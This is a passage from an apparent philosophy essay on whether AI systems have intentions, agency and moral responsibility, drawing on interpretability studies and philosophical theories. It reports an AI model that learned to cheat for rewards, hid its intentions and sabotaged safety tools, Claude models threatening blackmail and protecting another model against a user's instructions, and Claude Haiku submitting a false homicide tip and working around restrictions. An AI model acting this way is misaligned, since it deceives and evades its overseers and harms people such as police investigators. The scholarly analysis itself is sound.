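| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% |

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" about 75 per cent of the time, regardless of which concept the researchers had planted. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. Some of the apparent detection may also come from a tendency to say yes. At one of the better settings, Qwen agreed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It noticed planted concepts more often than that, so the tendency doesn't explain all of the detection. But intending something requires more than a sense that something is odd, because a person who could tell only that she had some plan for Thursday wouldn't know what to do next.

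In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) studied a more natural kind of choice in Llama-3.1-70B. They gave it eight open-ended prompts, such as one asking it to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and collected 50 answers to each. The version trained as an assistant chose the same topic much more often than the version trained only to predict text. When the researchers started the assistant's answer with a different topic, its predictions of later words became less certain.

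In another test, researchers asked the assistant to judge whether somebody else had written the start of its answer. While it was judging, they replaced the stored activity for the user's question with activity from a more specific question, such as a request to describe haggis, but left the answer unchanged. In all eight subjects, the swap could make the assistant wrongly report that somebody else had started an answer it had produced freely. In the five subjects where it reliably detected an opening written by somebody else, the opposite swap made it miss that opening.

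G. and Lindsey interpret the stored activity as the model's intent, but it is also the model's record of the question. After the first swap, the model has an answer about, say, pizza and a record of being asked about haggis. It could conclude that somebody had tampered with the answer just because it doesn't fit the question. The swap therefore can't distinguish a record of what the model meant from a record of what the user asked. The detections before any swap are better evidence of access, because haggis is a good answer to a request for an interesting food. Even there, the model might be working out afresh what it would normally say.

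Models can also recognise their own text in a less explicit way. G. and Lindsey found that each of five assistant models was more certain of the next word when reading its own answers than when reading another model's. The effect was almost absent in the smallest models they tested. It seems to arise partly because a model gives its own words a higher probability, and it works through a different mechanism from the one that produces the model's explicit reports. Similarly, Ruth may find an old email of hers familiar without remembering what she meant by it.

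A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its output. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Internally, one set of features had estimated the sum at about 92 while another had computed its last digit, 5, and combining the two gave 95. The model had learned to describe addition separately from learning to do it, and its description matched the method people learn at school.

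### People also get their reasons wrong

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the processes behind their judgments, and explain those judgments with whatever theory seems plausible. In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered.

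In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had picked it. People noticed the switch at once on only 13 per cent of these trials, and on no more than 26 per cent even counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed. Many explained their choice by pointing to details that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

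The face-swapping experiment closely resembles the "bread" experiment. In both, an experimenter tampers with a choice and gets a made-up explanation for it. Without the planted concept, the models did better than the people, because they usually disavowed the word. But "bread" after an unrelated sentence is much easier to spot than one face swapped for a similar one. A fairer comparison would require planting a word that the model was nearly as likely to have chosen itself.

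These studies show that someone can have intentions and still explain their choices incorrectly. The shoppers were wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings, but nobody concludes that they had no aims. It would be inconsistent to treat Claude's mistaken account of how it adds numbers as proof that Claude has no intentions.

The human errors are mostly about *why* people chose something, though. The shoppers still knew that they were choosing stockings, and Ruth is unlikely to be wrong about whether she is writing an apology or an invoice. In choice blindness, people come closer to being wrong about *what* they did, but only after being tricked, and about a choice that hardly mattered to them. Practical knowledge is knowledge of *what* one is doing, so the human errors are weaker evidence that a model could have intentions without being able to tell what it is in the middle of doing.

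### What different philosophers could make of the evidence

A causal theorist, an Anscombean and a sceptic could accept all these results and still draw different conclusions from them.

| Finding | Causal theorist | Anscombean | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the planned rhyme changes the whole line | A state with a goal guides the steps towards it | The model must also be able to give the rhyme as its reason for writing "like" | The model is predicting text further ahead |
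| An agent keeps to its goal for 100,000 tokens | It has the stability that intentions need | Its steps may form one action, each for the sake of the next | The goal was in its input all along |
| Planting "bread" makes the model accept the word | Its report depends on an earlier state | It consults a record of itself, as an observer would | It accepts any word that its activity makes likely |
| Its account of adding 36 and 59 is false | People misdescribe mental processes too | This is damaging if the steps were something it was doing on purpose | Its accounts of itself imitate human ones |

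The causal theorist has the strongest case on rhymes, because the experimenters changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. But she must also show that the model has a desire as well as a plan. Functionalists could say that the model's trained tendency to complete the couplet counts as a desire, but realists about belief and desire would want evidence that "rabbit" means something to the model.

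The Anscombean can reasonably object that the access experiments test the wrong thing, because practical knowledge guides an action while it is still under way. In these experiments, the model answers questions about a word after the word has appeared, when even a person might have to look back.

Some sceptics think that no such experiment could matter. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that making a commitment means having a position in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and stop taking your word. A model could monitor its own states perfectly and still not have that position. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position, but holds that behavioural evidence could never establish that it has one.

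This is plausible for promises, which are made to somebody, but less plausible for intentions. Ruth can intend to go for a walk at lunchtime without being answerable to anyone for it. So Fenoglio may be right that a language model cannot make a promise, but the model could still have a state that plays the same role in its outputs as Ruth's intention plays in her walk.

### An experiment that could divide them

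Suppose researchers ask a model to choose between two equally good days, Monday and Tuesday, for a meeting and not to reveal its choice yet. They vary irrelevant details of the request, such as the invitees' names, until the model picks each day about half the time. Before the model makes any arrangements, they give it unrelated work, such as summarising a report.

While the model is doing unrelated work, researchers find the state that stands for "Monday" and change it to "Tuesday", leaving the text and the model's record of the request unchanged. If the model then books a room for Tuesday and works out when to send the agenda for a Tuesday meeting, the state has persisted through a distraction and guided several later steps. If it books Monday, it has probably worked out the day again from the request. The causal theorist would count booking Tuesday as good evidence of an intention, especially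 if the model reconsidered after learning that the building is closed that day.

The Anscombean would want a further test. In a new run, after the model has chosen Monday but before it has written either day, the researchers ask which day it is arranging the meeting for. They then insert a tool call that books a room for Tuesday. A model with practical knowledge should answer "Monday" and correct the booking, like a shopper who puts back the margarine and gets butter. A model that only reads its own record would report that it is arranging a Tuesday meeting and send out a Tuesday agenda. A sceptic who thinks models just continue the text in front of them should predict the second result, and would have to explain the first if it occurred.

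Finding the state would be the hard part. The existing tools located planned words in only about half of the poems, and a choice of day might be spread over more of the network than a rhyme. Removing the state as well as replacing it would help, because a strong enough intervention can make a network act on a signal it normally ignores. If the model still booked Monday after the researchers had removed every trace of "Monday" they could find, either it never needed a stored choice or their tools had missed one.

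## Whose goals, and who is responsible

Even a language model that passed both tests would be arranging a meeting because a manager asked it to, and it would do what managers ask because a company trained it that way. The philosopher Elena Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that AI systems always depend in this way on goals that people built into them, and that people are therefore responsible for what the systems do.

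### The argument from borrowed goals

Popa's main example is software that monitors a user's mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that no programmer listed. If the signs are ambiguous, it overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the user to seek help. Its calculations explain how it arrived at a particular piece of advice. To explain why it errs on the side of caution, one has to mention the designers, who wanted people to seek help. Her argument is roughly this:

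1. A system is an agent only if it acts according to goals or norms.
2. An AI system can pursue goals without supervision and even set itself sub-goals, but people set the goals that those sub-goals serve.
3. A goal that others set for a system is not the system's own.
4. Only a being that acts on its own goals can be morally responsible.
5. Therefore, AI systems are not morally responsible for what they do.
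6. Responsibility lies instead with the people who set the goals and the institutions that approved and deployed the system.

Popa grants AI systems a minimal kind of agency, adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues, but drops their requirement that an agent's norms come from what sustains it. She denies that AI systems have moral responsibility. Keshet says the same of language models, arguing that they cannot make commitments.

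The third step is the most doubtful. Ruth didn't invent her goals either. Evolution gave her the wish to be liked, and her parents taught her to apologise when she upsets other people's plans. Yet nobody would conclude from this that her email pursues her parents' goal instead of hers.

Popa answers that nobody designed Ruth. Biologists can say that an animal's colouring is "for" hiding from predators and explain it by natural selection, without any designer. But when engineers say what a program is for, they mean it literally. On this view, a goal is borrowed if somebody put it there to serve their own purpose.

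But parents have purposes too. A father who wants a pianist in the family might drill his daughter until she loves playing. Thirty years later, after his death, she might still play every evening with nobody listening. He instilled the goal for his own reasons, but the goal is hers. A defender of the third step could reply that she has had thirty years to give up the piano. That may be right, but then the goal is hers because she could have reconsidered it, and an AI system might be able to do that too.

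Popa also considers artificial organisms that reproduce because scientists found this cheaper than building each generation from scratch. She holds that their reproduction would serve the research project. This purpose explains why the organisms exist, but it is a poorer explanation of why one that escaped into a pond would keep feeding and dividing after the project lost its funding.

### Manipulated agents

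Philosophers have invented cases to test when the origin of a goal matters. Alfred Mele imagined two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because she has come to value hard work over many years. Beth is just as talented but has other interests, so their dean hires brainwashers who give her Ann's values overnight. The two women then work with equal enthusiasm. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control what she values.

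The brainwashers overrode values that Beth already had. Developers also adjust a language model's weights without its agreement, but a network with random weights has no values to override. Training is closer to another of Mele's stories, in which a goddess called Diana assembles a fertilised egg so precisely that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will do one particular thing thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally, thinks the matter over and does it. Diana never overrode anything he cared about, because he did not exist before she made him.

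Philosophers disagree about whether Ernie is responsible. Derk Pereboom uses a series of cases to argue that nobody is responsible. In the first, neuroscientists control the reasoning of a man named Plum, who commits a murder for selfish reasons. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, a strict community trained him, and in the last he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier events determine everything. Pereboom finds no difference between neighbouring cases that could affect Plum's responsibility, so he concludes that if Plum is blameless in the first case, he is blameless in the last. His critics either point to a difference or accept that Plum is to blame even when somebody manipulated him.

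Whoever is right, Beth writes papers and Ernie does what Diana planned. Both are acting, and both want what they are aiming at. So a goal can be someone's own in the sense needed for acting on it, even if it isn't their own in the sense needed for blame. If "own" has the first meaning, the third step of Popa's argument is false. If it has the second, the step needs a defence that doesn't also excuse everyone whose upbringing thoroughly shaped their goals.

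### Goals that no designer chose

The second step, that people set an AI system's ultimate goals, has become harder to defend since Popa wrote. Butlin argues that a system's goal depends on which feedback its learning served to promote. On this account, if engineers train a robot cleaner on Russell and Norvig's faulty measure, its goal is to pick up dirt, even though nobody wanted it to have that goal.

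In research published in November 2025, Anthropic trained an experimental model on real coding tasks to study what happens when a model learns to cheat for its rewards. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though no one had trained or instructed it to do any of this.

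A model's goal may even come from internet text rather than from the reward. Claude models threatened blackmail in tests, and Anthropic now believes the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The people who wrote that text weren't designing anything, and many of them presumably meant it as a warning. Anthropic also describes later simulations in which models pursued their "own motivation" against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. Here "own" need only mean that the user didn't supply the motivation.

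Popa wrote partly in reply to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. If a machine's behaviour depends more on what it has encountered than on what its programmers wrote, they can't foresee or control it, and it seems unfair to blame them. One of his examples is a robot toy that learns to run around the apartment and injures a child in a collision. Popa answers that we should judge the toy by the goal its makers gave it, to entertain, and by other norms, such as not hurting anyone. The toy met its goal but broke one of those norms, so its makers should have designed and tested it better.

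This answers well who should deal with the toy. But it uses the makers' goals as a standard for judging what the toy did, whereas in the second step they were supposed to be the goals the system was pursuing. No designer's goal explains why a model sabotages a safety tool.

The sixth step can hold without the second. If a dog bites a postman, its owner is responsible, even though the dog's goals are its own. People who make or release something that can do harm have a duty to control it, regardless of whose goals it pursues.

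### A reward function the agent cannot change

In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Chandra Sripada traces the problem to how reinforcement learning works. Every such system needs a *reward function*, which determines how much reward each outcome brings. Suppose an agent gets 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. It may end up with grapes by accident or because it misjudges where its moves lead. But if its estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will always go for the cheese.

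If we replace cheese with something bad and grapes with something good, the agent can't do the good thing knowingly and competently. It can't learn to prefer the good thing either, because the reward function is the standard by which it learns everything else. Sripada concludes that we cannot properly blame such an agent for the bad things it does, and calls this view *RL incompatibilism*.

He considers several ways to rescue the agent's responsibility:

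- **A larger world.** More states and moves give the agent more routes to the same reward.
- **Randomness.** The agent becomes less predictable but gains no control.
- **Learning the reward function.** The agent would need a higher-order reward function to choose between the candidates, and somebody or something has to fix that one in advance.
- **A formal goal.** An agent rewarded for doing "whatever morality requires" could reason its way to better principles. But an agent rewarded for whatever serves its selfish interests could follow the same reasoning and have no motive to act on it.
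- **Learning from enough evidence.** Two people who begin with different beliefs can converge on the truth if they see enough evidence, so perhaps agents with different aims could converge too. Sripada replies that beliefs correspond to the agent's learned estimates. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy, which evidence doesn't change.

Galen Strawson argued that to be responsible for an action, you must also be responsible for the desires and principles behind it. That leads to a regress, since you would have acquired those desires and principles on the basis of earlier ones. Sripada's argument doesn't rely on this regress or on the premise that the distant past determines everything we do.

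The argument needs the premise that an agent who can't knowingly do otherwise isn't responsible, and many philosophers reject that premise. Suppose Ruth cares so much about other people's time that she could never knowingly leave five of them waiting. She would still deserve credit for writing to them. Sripada could reply that she deserves less credit if somebody installed her concern for others, but he would then be relying on a judgment about cases like Ernie's, on which philosophers disagree.

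The argument also fits some systems better than others. A language model with fixed weights receives no rewards while it works, and the goals it learned may differ from what earned rewards in training, as in the sabotage case. Such a model can knowingly do something its training reward function would have scored badly. It didn't choose its weights, but excusing it for that reason leads back to Strawson's regress.

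One could obviously reply to Sripada that scientists model people as reinforcement learners too. He lists such models of how people spend money, direct their attention, control their movements and deliberate. His account also allows for aims that look nothing like a built-in reward. A child who enjoys being with his father and watching athletes may become attached to the Detroit Lions, after which the team's wins are themselves rewarding.

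Sripada accepts that if people are reinforcement learners, they aren't truly responsible either, and he considers it an open empirical question whether they are. Someone who is certain that at least some murderers deserve blame can instead conclude that people aren't reinforcement learners of this kind or that RL incompatibilism is false. The argument gives a reason to treat AI systems differently from people only if people have some other architecture. Success in modelling particular human choices doesn't show that one fixed reward function underlies all of them.

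### Agency as something people attribute

Popa and Sripada both start by looking for facts about a system, then ask whether it can be responsible. Other writers think this is the wrong place to start.

Luciano Floridi's description of AI as agency without intelligence goes back to his work with Jeff Sanders. In 2004 they argued that whether something is an agent depends on the *level of abstraction*, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to track. At the level they recommend, an agent interacts with its environment, can operate without outside influence and adapts through experience. None of these criteria requires understanding, and Floridi and Sanders thought a system could even be a moral agent without mental states or responsibility. The philosopher Deborah Johnson objected that their level of abstraction leaves out the people who design such systems and the social setting in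 which the systems operate. Popa agrees, but thinks the objection shows only that Floridi and Sanders's account of artificial agency is incomplete.

Schreiber (2024), in *Reconsidering Agency in the Age of AI*, requires even less for agency. On his account, an agent must be able to influence an environment and bring about effects, and must in some sense be the author of those effects, but it need not be a person or have intentions. This account is useful for tracing the influence of systems such as recommenders, which can change what millions of people watch. But until somebody explains how something without intentions can be an author, it is hard to tell which causes the account excludes.

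In *Artificial Systems*, Fabio Tollon argues that people ascribe agency to things rather than finding it "out there", and that when they ask whether something is an agent, they want to know whether it is responsible for its actions. He would rather ask how AI systems should fit into our lives than look for metaphysical criteria for agency. His view may well explain why lawyers and regulators care about the question. It works less well as an account of agency, because a biologist can ask whether a spider is moving its leg or the wind is moving it without asking whether the spider is responsible.

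Timaite and Castelle develop the social view in more detail. They borrow a scheme from linguistic anthropology that divides agency into *flexibility* and *accountability*. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to accomplish something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the behaviour, and that the agent can have a right or a duty to behave in a certain way. They applied the scheme to six definitions from 1990s AI research. All of them included control, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any kind of accountability, which was an obligation to return favours. They conclude that AI researchers wrongly treat agency as a property of individuals.

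One illustration of shared agency is a person who walks, then drives, then sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car. The company that built the self-driving car has taken over much of the control, and people argue about who is answerable for a crash. The example shows convincingly that control and accountability can belong to different parties, and that several parties can share each of them.

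It doesn't show that agency consists in accountability. A castaway whom everyone believes dead still acts when she catches fish, although nobody is holding her accountable. Timaite and Castelle could reply that people would hold her accountable if they found her. But those people would be responding to what she had done on the island, so she must have acted before anyone attributed the actions to her.

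### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test at Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the company had told the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of these pages was about the homicide and had a form for tips.

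The model falsely wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page didn't describe a suspect. The model's instructions, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but didn't rule out submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

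No employee chose the website or wrote the tip. If anything submitted the tip the way Ruth sends an email, it was the model together with the software that ran it. Davidson's point that one action has many descriptions helps us work out what that system did on purpose, if it does anything on purpose.

| Description | Evidence that the system aimed at this |
|---|---|
| Performed an example task | Strong, because this was the job Anthropic gave it |
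| Submitted a form | Fairly strong, because the task it generated was to fill in this form |
| Gave information to the police | Unclear, because it may not have distinguished a live page from an exercise |
| Deceived the police | Weak, because the transcript suggests that it was making up example content |

The last row relies on Anthropic's own reading of the transcript, which the company says may change. The form's blank contact fields seem to support that reading, because a tip that asks the police to get in touch but gives no name or contact details would be a strange way to deceive anyone. However, the instructions also prohibited entering personal data, which may be why the model left those fields blank.

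If Ruth had thought she was typing the same words into a practice page, she would have submitted a false tip without lying. If she had realised that detectives might read it, she would have been reckless at best. Anthropic could test which case the model resembles by rerunning the task on an offline copy of the page, with and without a note that the police act on these tips. If the note stopped the model from making up a sighting, it probably made one up in July because it didn't recognise that the page was real. If it made one up despite the note, that explanation would be much less plausible.

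In a separate evaluation, the same model had instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. That looks like a mistake in carrying out an instruction. In Philadelphia the model broke no explicit rule about forms, so the fault lies at least partly in the instructions. The case also doesn't fit Anthropic's explanation for most of the incidents it disclosed, that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task.

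Popa's approach works well here. Anthropic wanted example tasks, and it got one that broke a norm against giving the police false information. The company could not have predicted this particular tip, but Matthias's responsibility gap is still narrow, because anyone who sends a model to random live web pages can predict that some will have forms whose submission affects other people.

Part of the complaint is about Anthropic's conduct, regardless of what Claude is. The company was responsible for supervising the test and reporting what went wrong. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

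Timaite and Castelle warn that companies may call a model an agent to shift blame onto it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) makes Claude the grammatical subject in cases such as "Claude submitting a sensitive form", and it describes the impact as minimal. But the police criticised the company. Anthropic ended the testing process and added a check for future tests, and it later cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can reliably catch such behaviour. So one can say that Claude submitted the tip and still hold Anthropic accountable.

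If Sripada is right and people are reinforcement learners, Anthropic's engineers don't truly deserve blame for the tip any more than Claude does. The city's demand for stronger safeguards would still make sense, because safeguards can prevent another false tip even if no one deserves blame for this one.

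## Whether agency comes in degrees

Whether Claude sent the false tip in Philadelphia seems to be a yes-or-no question. Some philosophers accept this and look for a threshold that separates agents from everything else. Others think a yes or no leaves out most of what matters about AI systems, and would rather describe how much of each relevant ability a system has. They treat agency like physical fitness, which combines different abilities that a person can have to different degrees. A marathon runner, for example, may struggle to lift a heavy suitcase.

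### Two lists of abilities

Dung describes a system's agency by its level on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks or maintains certain states in many situations | Compares the value of possible outcomes and chooses actions accordingly |
| Autonomy | Starts behaving without anyone activating it | Also relies mainly on what it has learned, and can develop goals its designer did not supply |
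| Efficacy | Changes a physical or virtual world while a person supervises and corrects it | Changes the physical world without human help |
| Planning | Has learned to do things for the sake of later rewards | Carries out coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | Has beliefs that can serve different goals | Acts for reasons that it can reflect on and endorse or reject |

Dung doesn't set an exact lower level for intentionality, so that entry gives the weaker of his two requirements. He also requires minimal goal-directedness for a score on any other dimension. A robot that moved entirely at random might start unprompted and knock over furniture, but it would score zero on every dimension because it has no goal. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, lacks efficacy but scores high on the other four dimensions.

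Chai and Railton list seven capacities, and the email system needs all of them to cancel a meeting well. It has to represent the calendar and the tools it could use (*representation*), work toward telling the right people (*goal-directedness*), estimate how well each option would serve that goal (*expectation*), and select one (*decision-making*). It also has to order the steps and keep track of them (*planning and self-monitoring*), notice when an email bounces and stop relying on that address (*learning*), and do all this without guidance (*autonomy*).

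Dung has no separate dimension for representation or learning, although he makes learning part of both planning and high autonomy. Chai and Railton have no counterpart to efficacy, so the person with locked-in syndrome could fully meet every criterion on their list. This is odd, because they set image classifiers aside for not acting. They mention self-reflection only as one of several additional features of more sophisticated agents, whereas Dung puts it at the top of a dimension. Neither list includes self-maintenance, which the biological account treats as essential, and Dung leaves out consciousness because it is hard to test for.

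*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) gives a third list, made up of interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity. Autonomy is the only term on all three lists, and Dung defines it differently from Chai and Railton.

### Six systems compared

Dung discusses several of the systems below, and the remaining scores apply his criteria. "Medium" means a system meets part of the higher standard.

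| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Low: restores one temperature after a disturbance | Low: switches unprompted but learns nothing | High: warms a real room without human help | None: has learned nothing about later effects | None: has no beliefs |
| Image classifier (AlexNet) | None: seeks no particular state | None: waits for a picture | None: only displays probabilities | None: training judged each label separately | None: has no goal for a reason to serve |
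| Game player (DQN) | Low: heads for high scores, but stores only the values of moves | Medium: plays unprompted and learned its moves, but has one fixed goal | Low: changes only a virtual world | Low: can give up points now for more later | None: cannot put what it has learned to other uses |
| Chatbot without tools | Low: steers varied conversations towards an answer | None: waits for a prompt | None: a person has to act on its text | Low: can prepare for later words | Disputed: discusses reasons, but may have none of its own |
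| Language-model agent in 2026 | High: can change its method when an action has a new effect | Medium: can start work itself, but people set most of its final goals | Medium: sends real messages and runs code, but rarely moves physical things | High: can work on one project for days | Disputed: revises plans for reasons, but describes its own states unreliably |
| Adult human (Ruth) | High: weighs outcomes and changes course | High: takes up goals nobody gave her | High: uses her own body | High: can plan years ahead | High: can reject a reason that tempts her |

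The chatbot's score for goal-directedness depends on how we interpret Dung's criterion. He denies that a pocket calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, because there is no state it keeps seeking. Yet he says the behaviour of large language models is best predicted by attributing to them the goal of predicting text accurately. If predicting the next word counts as a goal, predicting the right label for a picture seems to count too, and AlexNet's score would rise to "low". The chatbot has a stronger claim to goal-directedness if it returns to a user's question after an interruption.

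The language-model agent's high score for the same dimension is easier to check. Dung suggests outcome devaluation experiments, in which researchers make a reward worthless to an animal and see whether the animal immediately stops working for it. After the email system has sent two apologies, an engineer could tell it that the other three invitees already know about the cancellation. If it sends the remaining apologies anyway, it deserves a lower score.

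For Dung, one system has more agency overall than another when it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Ruth therefore has more agency than the thermostat, although they tie on efficacy. The thermostat and the chatbot can't be ranked, because the thermostat scores higher on autonomy and efficacy and the chatbot scores higher on planning.

The language-model agent can't be ranked above the thermostat either, because the thermostat scores higher on efficacy. Dung's efficacy criterion measures how directly a system acts on the physical world, not how much it can change there. Adding up the scores instead would require deciding how much planning is worth a given amount of efficacy. It would be better to separate the range of a system's effects from its independence in producing them.

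### What tools and long runs have changed

In 2024 Dung judged that language models on their own lacked efficacy, because they only produced text, and lacked autonomy, because they did nothing until prompted. This is still a fair description of the models alone, but developers now usually add other components when they build agents.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million tool calls by systems built on its models. About 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. One group of calls, which sent meeting reminders automatically, scored 7.6 out of 10 for independent operation. These figures are rough because Claude made the classifications and Anthropic couldn't see whether a person reviewed the results later. But an agent that sends an apology without approval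 has the efficacy that Dung found missing.

Some agents also start work without a direct request. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story, describes a coding agent called Devin that can watch a workplace chat and take up a problem without anyone tagging it. A person still has to install Devin and let it watch the chat, but somebody also has to launch a game-playing program, and Dung counts such programs as minimally autonomous.

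How long an agent runs unattended is some evidence of its ability to plan, though it partly reflects how much freedom people allow. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of work before a stop was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted under 25 minutes in October 2025 and over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was smooth across new model releases, which suggests that users were also trusting existing models with more.

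In a far longer project in August 2026, dozens of Claude agents worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* adds that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents checked one another's statements and revised their estimates of how long parts of the proof would take.

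This is strong evidence of long-term planning, but the software around the models also contributed. In earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded on a platform that stored a graph of which theorems depended on which. Ruth would also find it difficult to run an 11-day project without a calendar, so using the platform doesn't mean the agents didn't plan. But the score reflects the models and the platform together.

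The project is weaker evidence about intentionality. On the third day, one agent dropped its plan for proving a result after another agent pointed out a mistake. It revised its method for a good reason, but it didn't have to consider whether the theorem was worth proving. Chai and Railton note in their July 2026 update that people still mostly set the final goals, and that the systems' freedom is largely confined to sub-goals and plans.

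### The case for degrees

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the traditional definitions classify all AI systems alike. Davidson's theory excludes them all if none has beliefs and desires of its own. Longin argues that the three conditions proposed by Barandiaran and colleagues include them all. He therefore proposes a ladder of notions of agency, with Barandiaran and colleagues' broad notion at the bottom, Davidson's at the top and others in between.

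His candidate for an intermediate level is a *minimal theory of mind*, a simple ability to track what others are aiming at and what they have come across. Suppose Priya sees a notice that the meeting is in Room 4, and the organiser moves the meeting to another room while she is out. A system with this ability would predict that she will go to Room 4, even without a concept of belief. Psychologists have used the idea to explain how young children and apes succeed at similar tasks.

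The ladder's bottom and middle rungs both have problems. Longin places AI systems on the bottom rung by counting the energy they use and the goals programmers give them, but neither would satisfy Barandiaran and colleagues. The middle rung seems to measure social understanding more than agency. A solitary spider may not understand other animals' goals, but it is no less active when it repairs its web.

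Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue that thresholds based on adult psychology fit infants and animals poorly and also hinder investigations when something goes wrong. If a Tesla crashes on autopilot, investigators need to know which decisions the car made and which the driver made. The answer may vary with the setting, because a car that copes well on a motorway may be much less capable in a crowded city. The car may also have almost no *social* agency. When an ambulance has to pass, for example, drivers in Lisbon may be expected to mount the pavement, which would alarm pedestrians in San Francisco.

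The investigators need this detail, but they could get it without deciding whether the car has any agency. This is clearer in Symons and Abumusab's other example, anti-lock brakes, which adjust the pressure on each wheel faster than a driver could consciously respond. An engineer can find out whether the brakes worked, and whether the driver should have braked sooner, while treating the brakes as a mechanism.

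Describing agency in degrees is more informative when systems of the same broad type differ. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) uses Dung's profile for this reason. The healthcare systems that developers envisage differ in how far they work without supervision, and doctors may use some of them much as they use existing decision-support software. Calling them all agents would leave out how independently each one works, which is what a hospital most needs to know.

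Symons and Abumusab accept that moral responsibility may still need a threshold. A court can divide blame for a crash among several parties, but it first has to decide whether each of them is the kind of thing that can be at fault.

### The case for a threshold

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reply to Symons and Abumusab that having some agent-like qualities is categorically different from being an agent. They agree that older thresholds relied too heavily on human psychology. Their own has no requirement of life or consciousness, and concerns how a system's past, abilities and surroundings affect one another:

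- Its *accessible history* is what it has learned and achieved as an individual and can still draw on.
- Its *adaptive repertoire* is the set of ways in which it can affect its surroundings, and it can extend this set.
- Its *environment* is everything outside it.

In an agent, these three always influence what the system does and which goals it forms, and its actions and goals change them in turn. For example, a capuchin monkey starts with the goal of finding food and learns from its group to crack things open with a stone. It may then form the goal of cracking open objects that it has never seen another monkey try. This new goal comes from the monkey's own history, and pursuing it teaches the monkey more.

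In 2024 van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that language-model systems were not yet agents in the real world. They discussed Coscientist, which could plan a chemical reaction and carry it out with laboratory equipment. It had four fixed tools and started afresh after each experiment, so it lacked an adaptive repertoire and a lasting history. They also discussed a simulated town with characters controlled by a language model. The characters stored memories, drew conclusions from them and changed their plans when one of them organised a Valentine's party. Within the simulation, these characters fitted the model of agency. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggested combining the two designs and expected a system to meet their threshold for agency in the foreseeable future.

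Much of what they found missing is now common. Chai and Railton report that most modern agents have components for memory, tool use and continual adaptation. Suppose the email system keeps notes from month to month and finds that cancellations cause the most trouble for people who have booked travel. It starts checking for bookings before every cancellation and writes a small program to do so. It has now developed a new aim and a new tool from its own history, and both will affect what it learns next. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil could object that developers still control what such systems learn, but if the monkey qualifies, it is hard to see why this system would not.

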